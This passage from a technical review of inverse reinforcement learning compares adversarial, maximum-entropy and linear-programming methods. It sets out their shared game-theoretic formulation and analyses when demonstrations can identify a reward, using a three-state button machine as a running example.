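An algorithm can also score well in such tests without learning a good reward. In many simulated tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. Gleave and Toyer explain that implementations often treat the reward after that point as exactly zero, so a reward network whose output is always positive gives the robot a reason to stay upright, whatever else the network has learned. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, even a constant positive reward can produce behaviour that looks competent. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing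 algorithms on episodes of fixed length.

### The case for adversarial methods

Adversarial methods can learn a reward when the environment's dynamics are unknown, which the other two families, in their original forms, cannot do. The learner only needs to act in the environment and record what happens. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review covering both economics and machine learning, presents adversarial methods as the alternative when the Bellman equations cannot be solved.

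They also spare the user from choosing features. A neural-network reward can work from joint angles or, as in the almond task, from features that another network has extracted from camera images. The same review gives a statistical reason to expect this to work. Economists often estimate a model by matching averages from its simulations, called moments, to the data, and the result depends on which moments they pick. In large samples, adversarial estimation with a well-trained logistic discriminator becomes equivalent to matching moments with the best possible weights. The discriminator gives the most weight to the most informative differences between real and simulated behaviour.

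A third argument applies when the policy is too simple to reproduce the demonstrator exactly. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but the policy can represent only one bell-shaped range of steering angles. Fitting it directly to the recorded actions gives an average that steers into the obstacle. Finn and colleagues argue that adversarial training avoids this kind of averaging, because a classifier easily detects behaviour that no demonstrator shows. The policy does better if it passes on the same side every time, which avoids the crash but doesn't reproduce the variety in the drivers' behaviour.

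Adversarial learning is popular mainly because of its results in practice. AIRL has worked on simulated robots with continuous controls and on some Atari games, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts it to the reasoning of language models. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) calls adversarial learning the predominant approach to IRL, though the paper proposes a non-adversarial replacement.

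A method that doesn't use a model of the dynamics still needs access to the environment. Guided cost learning needed 90 trial runs on the physical robot to learn the plate task, and between 75 and 130 for each position of the cup. A roboticist can arrange these runs, and a simulator makes them easy. An economist with data on past job choices can't try out a half-trained policy in a real labour market, and would have to build a model of the market first.

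## How the three methods are related mathematically

Most of the methods so far are versions of one game, in which one player chooses a reward and the other chooses a policy. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats apprenticeship learning as a game. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) generalizes this formulation to also cover maximum-entropy and adversarial learning.

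### The reward player and the learner

Write ρ_E for the demonstrator's occupancy measure and ρ^π for the learner's. With Ho and Ermon's costs turned into rewards, the game is:

max over R, min over π of Σ ( ρ_E(s, a) − ρ^π(s, a) ) R(s, a) − ψ(R) − H(π)

The sum is the demonstrator's expected return minus the learner's. The reward player chooses R to maximise this difference minus a penalty ψ(R), which can be any convex function of the reward. An infinite penalty rules a reward out. The learner minimises the whole expression, so it maximises its own expected return plus the causal entropy H(π).

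When the reward player moves first, the game is IRL. The player looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does well even compared with the learner's best reply. With rewards w·φ and no penalty, the player maximises w·μ̂ − V(s₀), the same objective as maximum causal entropy IRL.

### The dual problem

Now let the learner move first. The reward player will reply with whichever reward is worst for the learner, so the learner solves

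min over π of ψ*( ρ_E − ρ^π ) − H(π), where ψ*(x) = max over R of Σ x(s, a) R(s, a) − ψ(R)

The function ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. It acts as a measure of how far apart the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures are. The learner therefore tries to make this difference small while keeping its policy as random as possible.

Ho and Ermon prove that the value of the game is the same whether the policy or the reward is chosen first. The flow constraints make the set of occupancy measures convex and bounded, and the causal entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure. The expression is therefore convex in ρ^π and concave in R, so a standard minimax theorem applies.

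The solution is a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. IRL finds the reward, and reinforcement learning on that reward then finds the policy. Anyone who only wants the policy can solve the dual directly.

Entropy matters in the second step because it makes the learner's best reply unique. Suppose the learner on the three-state machine gets no entropy bonus, but the demonstrator is soft-optimal. With state-only rewards, the learner can earn more reward than the demonstrator unless states A, B and C all have the same reward. The reward player therefore chooses equal rewards, under which every policy is optimal, so an agent trained on them need not behave like the demonstrator.

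### Changing the reward class

If ψ is zero for every reward, the reward player can choose rewards that turn any difference between the learner's and demonstrator's occupancy measures into an arbitrarily large gap in expected reward. The learner therefore has to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly, and the reward is a list of multipliers for the matching constraints, one for each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching is useless with limited data. If a short recording of the machine didn't include pressing *a* in state B, the learner could never press *a* there.

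If rewards are restricted to weighted sums of features, w·φ, the demonstrator's expected reward exceeds the learner's by w·(μ̂ − μ(π)), so the learner only has to match the demonstrator's feature expectations. Among the policies that do, it picks the one with the highest causal entropy, which is the maximum-entropy method. With an L1 penalty on w, the learner only has to match each feature expectation to within a margin, as in Dudík and Schapire's result.

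The apprenticeship methods come from limiting the weights w. Abbeel and Ng limited the length of w, which makes ψ* the straight-line distance between the two vectors of feature expectations. Syed and colleagues required the weights to be at least zero and sum to 1, which makes ψ* the learner's largest shortfall on any basis reward. This shortfall is negative when the learner outperforms the demonstrator on every basis reward, so it is not a true distance.

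Junca and Leiva's prior beliefs about the reward also fit this framework. If we ignore their bound on the size of rewards and set the penalty to k times the squared distance from a prior reward R̂, the reward player's best reply is R̂ + (ρ_E − ρ^π)/(2k). This raises the prior reward wherever the demonstrator goes more often than the learner. The learner, which has no entropy bonus, maximises its return under R̂ minus 1/(4k) times the squared distance between the two occupancy measures. A larger k therefore makes the learner follow the prior more and copy the demonstrator less.

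### Removing the entropy

Without entropy, the game is linear in the occupancy measure. If there is also no further penalty and the reward class is polyhedral, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities define it, the reward player always has a best reply at a corner of the class. The learner then needs only one inequality per corner, so the game becomes a linear program. For weighted averages of basis rewards, the corners are the basis rewards, and the result is the 2008 program.

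Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, worked out what the dual of that program computes. Its unknowns are the reward weights w and a value V(s) for each state:

minimise Σ d₀(s) V(s) − Σ ρ_E(s, a) R_w(s, a)

subject to V(s) ≥ R_w(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') for every state and action

The lowest value the first term can take is the best possible return under R_w, so the minimum for a given w is the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of that return. This shortfall is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal under R_w. So if any reward in the class makes the demonstrator optimal, the solutions are all the rewards in the class that do. Junca and Leiva extend the result to any convex class.

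In the machine example, the basis rewards are "is in A", "is in B" and "is in C", and the demonstrator always presses c. Every set of weights in which C's weight is at least as large as each of the others solves the dual. This includes the true reward scaled to sum to 1, (0, 1/3, 2/3), but also the uninformative (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

### The exception: Ng and Russell's margin

Kamoutsi and colleagues note that their program differs from Ng and Russell's, which also looks for rewards that make the demonstrator optimal. In the game, the learner can choose the demonstrator's own policy, so without entropy or a penalty the demonstrator's lead can never exceed zero, and all the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal tie at zero. Ng and Russell compare the demonstrator's action with the best *other* action in each state, so their margin can be positive. Their program also counts every state equally,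 including states that the demonstrator never visits, whereas the game weights states by how often the players visit them.

The margin is better understood as a rule for choosing among the game's tied solutions than as part of the game itself. The margin program can be written as a case of the game by defining ψ as the L1 penalty minus the margin, and as infinite for any reward that breaks Ng and Russell's constraints. This ψ is convex, but the learner then has no influence on the result, because its best reply earns exactly the demonstrator's return under every permitted reward.

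### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Linear reward classes are easy to work with but can miss what the demonstrator cares about, while an unrestricted class overfits. GAIL allows any positive reward and charges a penalty that depends on the demonstrations:

ψ(R) = Σ ρ_E(s, a) [ R(s, a) − log( 1 − exp(−R(s, a)) ) ]

To see what this does, define D = 1 − exp(−R), which lies between 0 and 1. The first term of the penalty cancels the demonstrator's return, and the reward player's objective becomes

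Σ ρ_E(s, a) log D(s, a) + Σ ρ^π(s, a) log( 1 − D(s, a) )

This is the objective of a GAN's discriminator, applied to state-action pairs. Here D is the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator, whereas Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that it came from the learner. Substituting the best discriminator, D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ^π), gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, apart from a constant. This divergence is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the occupancy measures ρ_E and ρ^π from their average, though many authors halve the sum. It is zero only when the two measures are identical, so it penalises any difference in behaviour.

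The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Take one gradient step on the classifier, a neural network, to separate the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's.
3. Improve the policy on the reward −log(1 − D), with a limit on how much its action probabilities can change.

Ho and Ermon's experiments on simulated robots test the effect of the reward class fairly directly. They compared GAIL with two apprenticeship methods that used the same policy network, kind of policy update and amount of practice. The table gives scores for the largest set of demonstrations in each task, 240 trajectories for Humanoid and 25 for the others.

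| Task | Linear rewards, limited length | Weighted averages of basis rewards | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,331 | 3,459 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Half-Cheetah | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

The linear classes were adequate for Hopper, but on Ant they did far worse than a random policy, which scores −70. Better basis functions might have helped. On Reacher, an arm-reaching task, GAIL needed more demonstrations than behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions.

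These are scores for policies, and the reward that GAIL leaves behind is another matter. On the machine, suppose the learner starts by pressing buttons at random from A. The best classifier gives these rewards:

| State | Press a | Press b | Press c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.20 |

They correctly steer the learner towards pressing c and being in C. But once the learner matches the demonstrator, D is ½ and the reward is log 2, or 0.69, in all nine cells. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey, also gives D = ½ everywhere as the equilibrium. The demonstrator's lead is then zero whatever the reward is, so the reward player can only minimise its penalty, which is lowest at log 2. Any demonstrator would produce the same flat reward. AIRL avoids this by building the policy's action probabilities into its classifier.

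An entropy bonus for the learner changes the result slightly, because the learner stops short of an exact match. D then stays away from ½, and the reward explains the learner's policy, which is more random than the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon used an entropy bonus on only one of their nine tasks, Reacher.

### Taking the temperature to zero

The weight α on the entropy, often called the temperature, connects the maximum-entropy and linear-programming models of the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon note that making every reward in the class larger has the same effect as making α smaller. With a general α, the soft value of a state is

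V(s) = α log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

With three actions, the soft value lies between the highest action value and that value plus α log 3, so the soft Bellman equations become the hard ones as α goes to zero.

On the machine, the probability of pressing the button for state x is proportional to exp( 0.5 × R(x) / α ). The last column of the table gives the approximate standard error of a learner's estimate of the gap between B and A from 1,000 presses, when the learner knows α and the true gap is 1.

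| α | a | b | c | Expected presses of a in 1,000 | Standard error of R(B) − R(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 | 186 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 90 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.075 | 0.918 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.05 | Usually no estimate |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No estimate |

A slightly more careful demonstrator, with a lower α, is more informative because each unit of reward has a larger effect on the press rates. If α is too low, though, presses of a become too rare to count. At α = 0.1, about 96% of records of this length contain none, and the learner can no longer tell how far A is below B. In principle, the learner could work out the gap from the exact press rates at any α above zero. At α = 0, it could infer nothing about A relative to B beyond Ng and Russell's condition.

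Hard-optimal demonstrators are nearly always this uninformative because, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, a single action generically has the highest value in each state, so the demonstrator never takes the others. If two actions do tie, as b and c do with rewards of (0, 2, 2), a soft-optimal demonstrator presses both equally often however small α is, whereas a hard-optimal one might always press b.

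### Assumptions, reward classes and algorithms

| Method | Entropy weight | Rewards allowed | How it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's first program | 0 | State-only and bounded, chosen by margin and L1 penalty | One linear program |
| Syed and colleagues' program | 0 | Weighted averages of basis rewards | One linear program |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1 | Weighted sums of features | A full planning problem for each change of weights |
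| Guided cost learning | 1 | Neural network | Small policy steps, corrected by importance sampling |
| GAIL | Usually 0 | Any positive reward, with the classifier penalty | Small steps on policy and classifier |
| AIRL | 1 | Neural network, often split into reward and shaping | Small steps on policy and classifier |

When the goal is to learn a reward, the entropy weight α is an assumption about the demonstrator, because it determines what the demonstrator's actions imply about the reward. If α is 1, pressing b counts as a mistake of a certain size, but if α is 0, it proves that no other action is better. GAIL aims to learn a policy, so there the entropy weight is only a setting to tune.

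The reward class and the penalty limit which rewards a method can attribute to the demonstrator, and they can be chosen separately from the entropy weight. A method isn't adversarial just because its reward is a neural network, or a linear program just because its reward is linear. The margin and the L1 penalty likewise affect which reward is selected without changing the model of how the demonstrator acts.

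Maximum-entropy and adversarial learning differ largely in their algorithms. Ho and Ermon describe the older maximum-entropy method as dual ascent, which solves the learner's whole problem before each small change to the reward. Guided cost learning improves the policy and the reward a little at a time. With the same reward class, deterministic dynamics and perfect optimisation, the two methods would reach the same saddle point, but neural networks remove the convexity that this guarantee depends on. According to Kamoutsi and colleagues, researchers had proved that GAIL reaches a global solution only for linear dynamics with linear or similarly simple costs; for general environments, they had proved only that it reaches a point where the gradient is zero.

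## Which rewards the demonstrations can single out

More demonstrations narrow down the demonstrator's policy, but past a certain point they stop narrowing down the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates estimating the policy from inferring the reward. The learner can estimate the policy by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. But even if the learner knows those action probabilities exactly, knows the dynamics, and has the right model of the demonstrator, it cannot uniquely determine the reward from the policy.

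### Hard-optimal demonstrators: a cone of rewards

A reward R(s, a) makes a demonstrator hard-optimal if it satisfies Junca and Leiva's inequalities for some list of values V. These require that no action in state s is worth more than V(s) and that the demonstrator's actions are worth exactly V(s). Any positive multiple of R also satisfies the inequalities, as does the sum of any two rewards that satisfy them, so these rewards form a convex cone.

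Every reward in the cone has the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') − δ(s, a)

where V can be anything and δ(s, a) is how far action a falls short of the best one. The shortfall is zero for the demonstrator's actions and can be any number from zero upwards for the rest. With m states, k actions and one demonstrated action per state, this gives m choices for V and m(k − 1) for the shortfalls, or mk in total. There are also mk rewards to find. The demonstrations therefore put limits on the reward but never reduce the number of dimensions in which it can vary.

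The cone includes the zero reward, for which V and all the shortfalls are zero. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, exclude it by assuming that the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action. An action that never appears must then be strictly worse, so its shortfall must be positive. They concede that this assumption may be demanding. If it fails, the learned reward may treat a good action as inferior because the demonstrator happened not to use it, but it will not make a bad action optimal.

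### Soft-optimal demonstrators: one reward for each value function

A soft-optimal policy satisfies log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s')

So once the policy is known, the value function determines the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that for every choice of V, this formula gives a reward whose soft-optimal policy is π and whose soft value function is V.

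To see why, pick any V and define R by the formula. Move the last term to the left, take exponentials and sum over the actions. The probabilities sum to one, which leaves

log Σₐ exp( R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') ) = V(s)

This is the soft Bellman equation, so V is a solution of it for the reward R. There can't be another. Suppose two solutions differ by at most d in any state. Averaging over next states cannot increase the largest difference, and neither can the log-sum-exp, while discounting multiplies it by γ. The two solutions therefore differ by at most γd, which is possible only if d is zero. V is thus the soft value function of R, and exp(Q − V) is the policy π that we started with. (Cao and colleagues reach the same conclusion with Jensen's inequality.)

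Now take two rewards, R and R', that produce the same policy and have soft values V and V'. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels log π:

R'(s, a) − R(s, a) = γ Σ P(s' | s, a) Φ(s') − Φ(s), with Φ = V − V'

This is potential shaping, averaged over the next state. Shaping always preserves the soft-optimal policy, and by the theorem it is the only change to a state-action reward that does. Kang credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with establishing the equivalent result for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002.

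With m states and k actions, there are mk rewards to find, but the policy gives only m(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The set of rewards that fit the policy therefore has m free numbers, one for each state.

Rewards that also depend on the next state are more ambiguous, because only their average over the possible outcomes affects behaviour. A soft-optimal agent values a gamble that gives a reward of 3 or −3 with equal chance the same as one that gives 100 or −100 with equal chance. Skalse and colleagues show that this averaging and potential shaping together account for all the ambiguity, and that Boltzmann-rational demonstrators leave the same ambiguity as soft-optimal ones.

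### The two sets on the three-state machine

If rewards depend only on the state, the hard-optimal demonstrator who always presses c restricts them only by the two inequalities from Ng and Russell's program, R(C) ≥ R(A) and R(C) ≥ R(B). The soft-optimal demonstrator's choices determine the rewards as (0, 1, 2), up to a constant added to all three.

State-action rewards require finding nine numbers. For the hard-optimal demonstrator, the three rewards for pressing c can be any numbers, and the other six have only upper limits. If the rewards for pressing c in A, B and C are set to their true values of 0, 1 and 2, the reward for pressing a in state A can be anything up to 1, and the reward for pressing b there can be anything up to 0.5.

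For the soft-optimal demonstrator, three numbers remain free. Each row of the table lists the rewards that follow from a different choice of V, for pressing a, b and c in each state.

| Chosen V for (A, B, C) | Rewards in A | Rewards in B | Rewards in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.36, 4.36, 5.36) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | −1.68, −1.18, −0.68 | −1.68, −1.18, −0.68 | −1.68, −1.18, −0.68 |
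| (0, 0, 4) | −1.68, −1.18, −2.68 | −1.68, −1.18, −2.68 | 2.32, 2.82, 1.32 |

The rewards in all three rows predict press rates of 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506 in every state. The first row is the true reward. In the last row, c has the lowest immediate reward in every state, but the demonstrator still presses it most often because it leads to C.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

A state-only reward is the most common restriction. If the reward doesn't depend on the action, then any difference in probability between two actions must come from where they lead:

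log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = γ Σ ( P(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, b) ) V(s')

This is why maximum entropy could recover (0, 1, 2) up to a constant from the machine's press rates. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general exactly when a constant V is the only kind whose expected next value, in every state, is the same for all actions. Recovery would fail if button a led to B instead. An agent that left A could then never return, so the reward in A would have no effect on its choices. The next section gives a version of this condition, called decomposability, for deterministic environments.

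There are usually more equations than unknown values, so we can also use the equations to test whether a state-only reward could explain the demonstrations. No such reward could if the machine's demonstrator pressed the buttons at different rates in different states. Cao and colleagues suggest that in such cases a learner could use the V that fits the equations best, which in a sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

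Features narrow the set in a similar way. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the rewards that remain are those in the original set that are also weighted sums of the features. If the machine's features are "is in B" and "is in C", A must have a reward of zero, and only (0, 1, 2) remains, with no constant that can be added to it. If "is in C" were the only feature, no reward would remain, because A and B would have equal rewards but the demonstrator presses b more often than a. With unlimited data, such a mismatch would show that the features are inadequate.

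Econometricians usually fix the reward of one action in each state instead. Kang sets out the argument. If action a has a known reward in state s, the reward formula for that action becomes an equation in V alone:

V(s) = R(s, a) − log π(a | s) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s')

This looks like the equation for the value of always taking action a, with −log π as an extra reward, and it has exactly one solution. Suppose the learner knows that pressing a on the machine pays 0 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C. In A, the equation is V(A) = 1.68 + 0.5 V(A), so V(A) = 3.36. Then V(B) = 1 + 1.68 + 0.5 V(A) = 4.36 and V(C) = 2 + 1.68 + 0.5 V(A) = 5.36. With these values, the formula gives the true reward for all nine pairs.

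Researchers often set the known reward to zero. Kang describes this as a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent, but it can still give the wrong reward. If the learner assumes that pressing a always has a reward of 0, it infers a value of 3.36 for every state, and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for pressing a, b and c in every state. These rewards predict the press rates perfectly, but they imply that the demonstrator likes pressing c, when it actually likes being in C. Fixing an action's reward in advance is safer when the action has a cost that somebody can look up. In Rust's model of bus maintenance, for example, the known action is replacing the engine, and the model includes the price of a new one.

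Other restrictions limit the choice to simple rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider demonstrators whose reward may change over time, which makes the ambiguity much worse because every time step adds its own free value function. One of their methods minimises the number of times the reward changes. Starting from the last step, it extends an interval backwards for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, then starts a new interval. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. Their other method assumes that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few unknown features. Finding the smallest number of features is a rank-minimisation problem, which convex methods can approximate. Both methods may pick the wrong reward if the demonstrator's real preferences changed more often, or were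 more complicated, than was needed to explain the behaviour.

### A second discount factor, environment or deadline

The learner can collect a different kind of data instead of making assumptions about the reward. Shaping trades immediate reward against future value, so demonstrations from two settings where the reward is the same but what follows differs can separate the two quantities.

Suppose two soft-optimal demonstrators use the machine with the same state-action reward, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. The first presses the buttons at the usual rates and the second at rates of 0.105, 0.259 and 0.636. Write V₁ and V₂ for their values. Both versions of the reward formula must give the same answer:

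log π₁(x) + V₁(s) − 0.5 V₁(x) = log π₂(x) + V₂(s) − 0.9 V₂(x)

where x stands for a button and for the state it leads to. Neither demonstrator's press rates depend on s, so V₁(s) − V₂(s) must be the same in every state, and the two value functions have the same gaps. The log-odds of b against a are 0.5 for the first demonstrator and 0.9 for the second. Comparing the equations for b and a gives

0.5 − 0.9 = (0.5 − 0.9) × ( V(B) − V(A) )

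so the gap in value between B and A is 1. The same calculation gives a gap of 2 between C and A. The reward is then (0, 1, 2) plus a constant, whichever button the demonstrator presses. Here the learner finds out that the reward depends only on the state, without having to assume it.

The general condition concerns pairs of functions w and w̃ that satisfy

w(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s' | s, a) w̃(s') for every state and action

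where the tildes mark the second demonstrator's discount factor and dynamics. If at least one of w and w̃ has to be constant in every such pair, Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

The researchers tested the result on a problem with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards and dynamics. Given the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, an optimiser run from six random starting points matched the policy closely each time but did not find the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, every run recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

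The discount factors need to be far apart. In the machine example, the learner divides a difference in log-odds by the difference in discount factors. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, an error of 0.02 in the log-odds becomes an error of 0.05 in the value gap. With 0.5 and 0.51, it becomes an error of 2, twice the gap between A and B. It would also be hard to find two people with identical rewards and known, different discount factors, as the method requires.

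Watching the same demonstrator in two environments is more practical, but not every change of environment helps. If an engineer swaps the destinations of buttons a and c and leaves b alone, b leads to state B on both machines. Adding 2 to the true reward for every press made in B and subtracting 1 for every press of b is then potential shaping on both machines, so neither policy changes. A demonstrator who likes being in B can therefore have the same two policies as one who dislikes being there but likes pressing b. If the engineer instead moves all three destinations, so that a leads to B, b to C and c to A, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

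A known deadline can have the same effect, because fewer future rewards remain as it approaches. Suppose the machine switches off after two presses, and the last press earns its own reward but not that of the state it leads to. On the last press, a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses each button with probability proportional to exp R(s, a). It chooses each one a third of the time, so the three buttons earn the same reward in any given state. On the first press, the rates are 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506, and these differences must therefore come entirely from the states the buttons lead to.

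Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues give an efficient test for whether demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant when the agent has a fixed number of steps. In a 5 × 5 grid with 15 steps and 10% of moves random, the test showed that they did, but not if the agent could never stay where it was. Cao and colleagues' analysis explains why. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, an agent that can't stay put changes colour with every move. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1/γ from every white one then changes the total discounted reward of all trajectories from a given start by the same amount, so it does not affect behaviour.

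### Choosing the tasks

In the examples so far, the learner does not choose its environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh) studies a learner that watches one person perform a series of tasks. The person has a state-only reward, such as a preference for courteous driving, that stays the same across tasks. Each task adds its own known reward, such as one for parking the car, and the person is hard-optimal for the sum of the two.

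Two personal rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. A hard-optimal demonstrator in a single task reveals nothing about the scale of the reward, but the known task rewards fix that scale, because doubling the personal reward would change how the person trades it off against the task rewards.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the reward by binary search. Suppose the reward of A on the machine is fixed at 0, and the learner knows that the rewards of B and C each lie between −3 and 3. In every task, the person can stay or move to A for good. The learner adds a bonus to each state and sees whether the person stays. The person stays when their own reward for the state plus the bonus is positive.

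| Task | Bonus in B | Choice in B | Range left for R(B) | Bonus in C | Choice in C | Range left for R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stay | 0 to 3 | 0 | Stay | 0 to 3 |
| 2 | −1.5 | Leave | 0 to 1.5 | −1.5 | Stay | 1.5 to 3 |
| 3 | −0.75 | Stay | 0.75 to 1.5 | −2.25 | Leave | 1.5 to 2.25 |
| 4 | −1.125 | Leave | 0.75 to 1.125 | −1.875 | Stay | 1.875 to 2.25 |

Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so the number of tasks depends on the desired accuracy and not on the number of states. Hard-optimal behaviour can therefore be very informative if the learner controls the demonstrator's options. The search depends on flawless choices, because one wrong choice discards the half of the range that contains the true reward.

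Usually nobody can design tasks so freely. In a second version of the problem, the tasks arrive in any order, even one chosen to make learning difficult. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. Amin and colleagues' algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward function still possible and acts on the one at its centre. After each correction, it discards about half of the ellipsoid and fits a smaller one around the rest. With d unknown rewards, the number of corrections grows at most as d² log(d/ε), and no algorithm can guarantee growth slower than d log(1/ε).

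This guarantee covers the agent's mistakes but does not ensure that it finds the personal reward. If the same task arrives every day, the agent can keep copying the first demonstration and learn nothing more. In a third version, the environment is fixed and the agent chooses only the task rewards. It can identify the personal reward if the available policies differ enough in how often they visit each state.

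### Which ambiguities matter for which use

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues treat both the data and the intended use as functions of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. The table applies this test to fully observed policies, for uses in the same environment as the demonstrations.

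| Use | Hard-optimal demonstrations | Soft-optimal demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Compute an optimal policy | Enough, if the demonstrator uses every optimal action | Enough |
| Predict how often a soft-optimal agent takes each action | Not enough | Enough |
| Measure how much return a policy loses | Not enough | Enough |
| Find out what the demonstrator values | Not enough | Not enough without a further restriction |

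For example, the linear program's reward of (0, 0, 1) gives the right optimal policy on the machine. But for a soft-optimal agent, it predicts press rates of 0.274, 0.274 and 0.452 instead of the correct 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506. Shaped rewards give the correct press rates and the correct differences in return.

Changing the environment can turn harmless ambiguity into a serious problem, which is the subject of the next section.

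Skalse and colleagues also compare demonstrations with other kinds of data. Suppose a judge compares pairs of short trajectories and chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. If the judge picks one step in B over nothing 73% of the time, then R(B) = 1, since e / (e + 1) = 0.73, with no unknown potential or constant. This calculation relies heavily on the exact formula for the judge's errors. Combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out rewards that the other allows, but Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar ambiguities when they come from a single environment.

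### States the demonstrator never visits

A soft-optimal demonstrator eventually tries every available action, so unlimited recordings miss only the states that no sequence of actions can reach. Recordings of a hard-optimal demonstrator miss many more states, such as B on the machine if the demonstrator starts in A.

The reward in an unvisited state can vary widely, but it is still constrained because the demonstrator could have gone there and didn't. Suppose pressing b in state B gives a reward of 100, so that staying there forever is worth 200. This is consistent with the recordings if pressing b gives −98 or less in A and −96 or less in C, because the trip to B is then not worth making. We can't tell from the recordings whether the demonstrator dislikes B or only dislikes getting there. If rewards depend only on the state, getting there can't have its own penalty, so R(B) can't exceed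 R(C).

None of the three families can fill these gaps from the data. A linear program that uses only recorded actions has no constraint on what the demonstrator would do in B, and an L1 penalty pulls the reward there towards zero. In maximum-entropy learning, a state that neither the demonstrator nor the model reaches contributes nothing to the gradient, so its reward keeps its initial value unless shared features or network parameters change it. An adversarial classifier gets no examples from such a state and extrapolates from others. If the learner's policy visits a state that the demonstrator never visits, the classifier lowers the reward there, but the lower reward shows only that the demonstrator did not go there.

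### Why a classifier cannot resolve the ambiguity

Adversarial methods have the same ambiguity as the maximum-entropy model they are based on. The classifier learns from the demonstrator's states and actions, which depend on the reward only through the demonstrator's policy. Two rewards that differ by shaping produce the same policy and therefore the same training examples, so a larger network or longer training would not resolve the ambiguity.

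AIRL's unrestricted reward, f = log π, is the member of the soft-optimal set with V = 0 in every state (the second row of the earlier table). Kang points out that econometricians already get the same information from the choice probabilities. Cao and colleagues say that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator, which amounts to setting V to a constant. That description fits AIRL's f, but not the 2008 algorithm in a deterministic environment, because that algorithm's backward pass counts everything that follows an action.

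AIRL splits f into a reward g(s) and a potential h(s) by adding the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. A maximum-entropy learner could make the same assumption without a classifier. According to Kang, the split also requires deterministic dynamics, a well-connected environment that the data cover, and training that reaches its exact optimum.

### One reward or the whole set

Most IRL algorithms return a single reward, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Skalse and colleagues note that the common response to ambiguity is to add assumptions until only one reward is left. They prefer to describe the ambiguity that remains under assumptions the user accepts, as some econometricians do. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues accept that one reward is fine for imitation, but they consider it necessary to find every reward that fits when the goal is to explain behaviour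 or use the reward in a new environment. They cite a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues for this approach.

Suppose button c breaks, and the learner has only a record of a hard-optimal demonstrator pressing it. Some rewards in the feasible set favour a and others favour b. A learner that keeps the whole set can report that the data do not determine which of the two is better, and request another demonstration.

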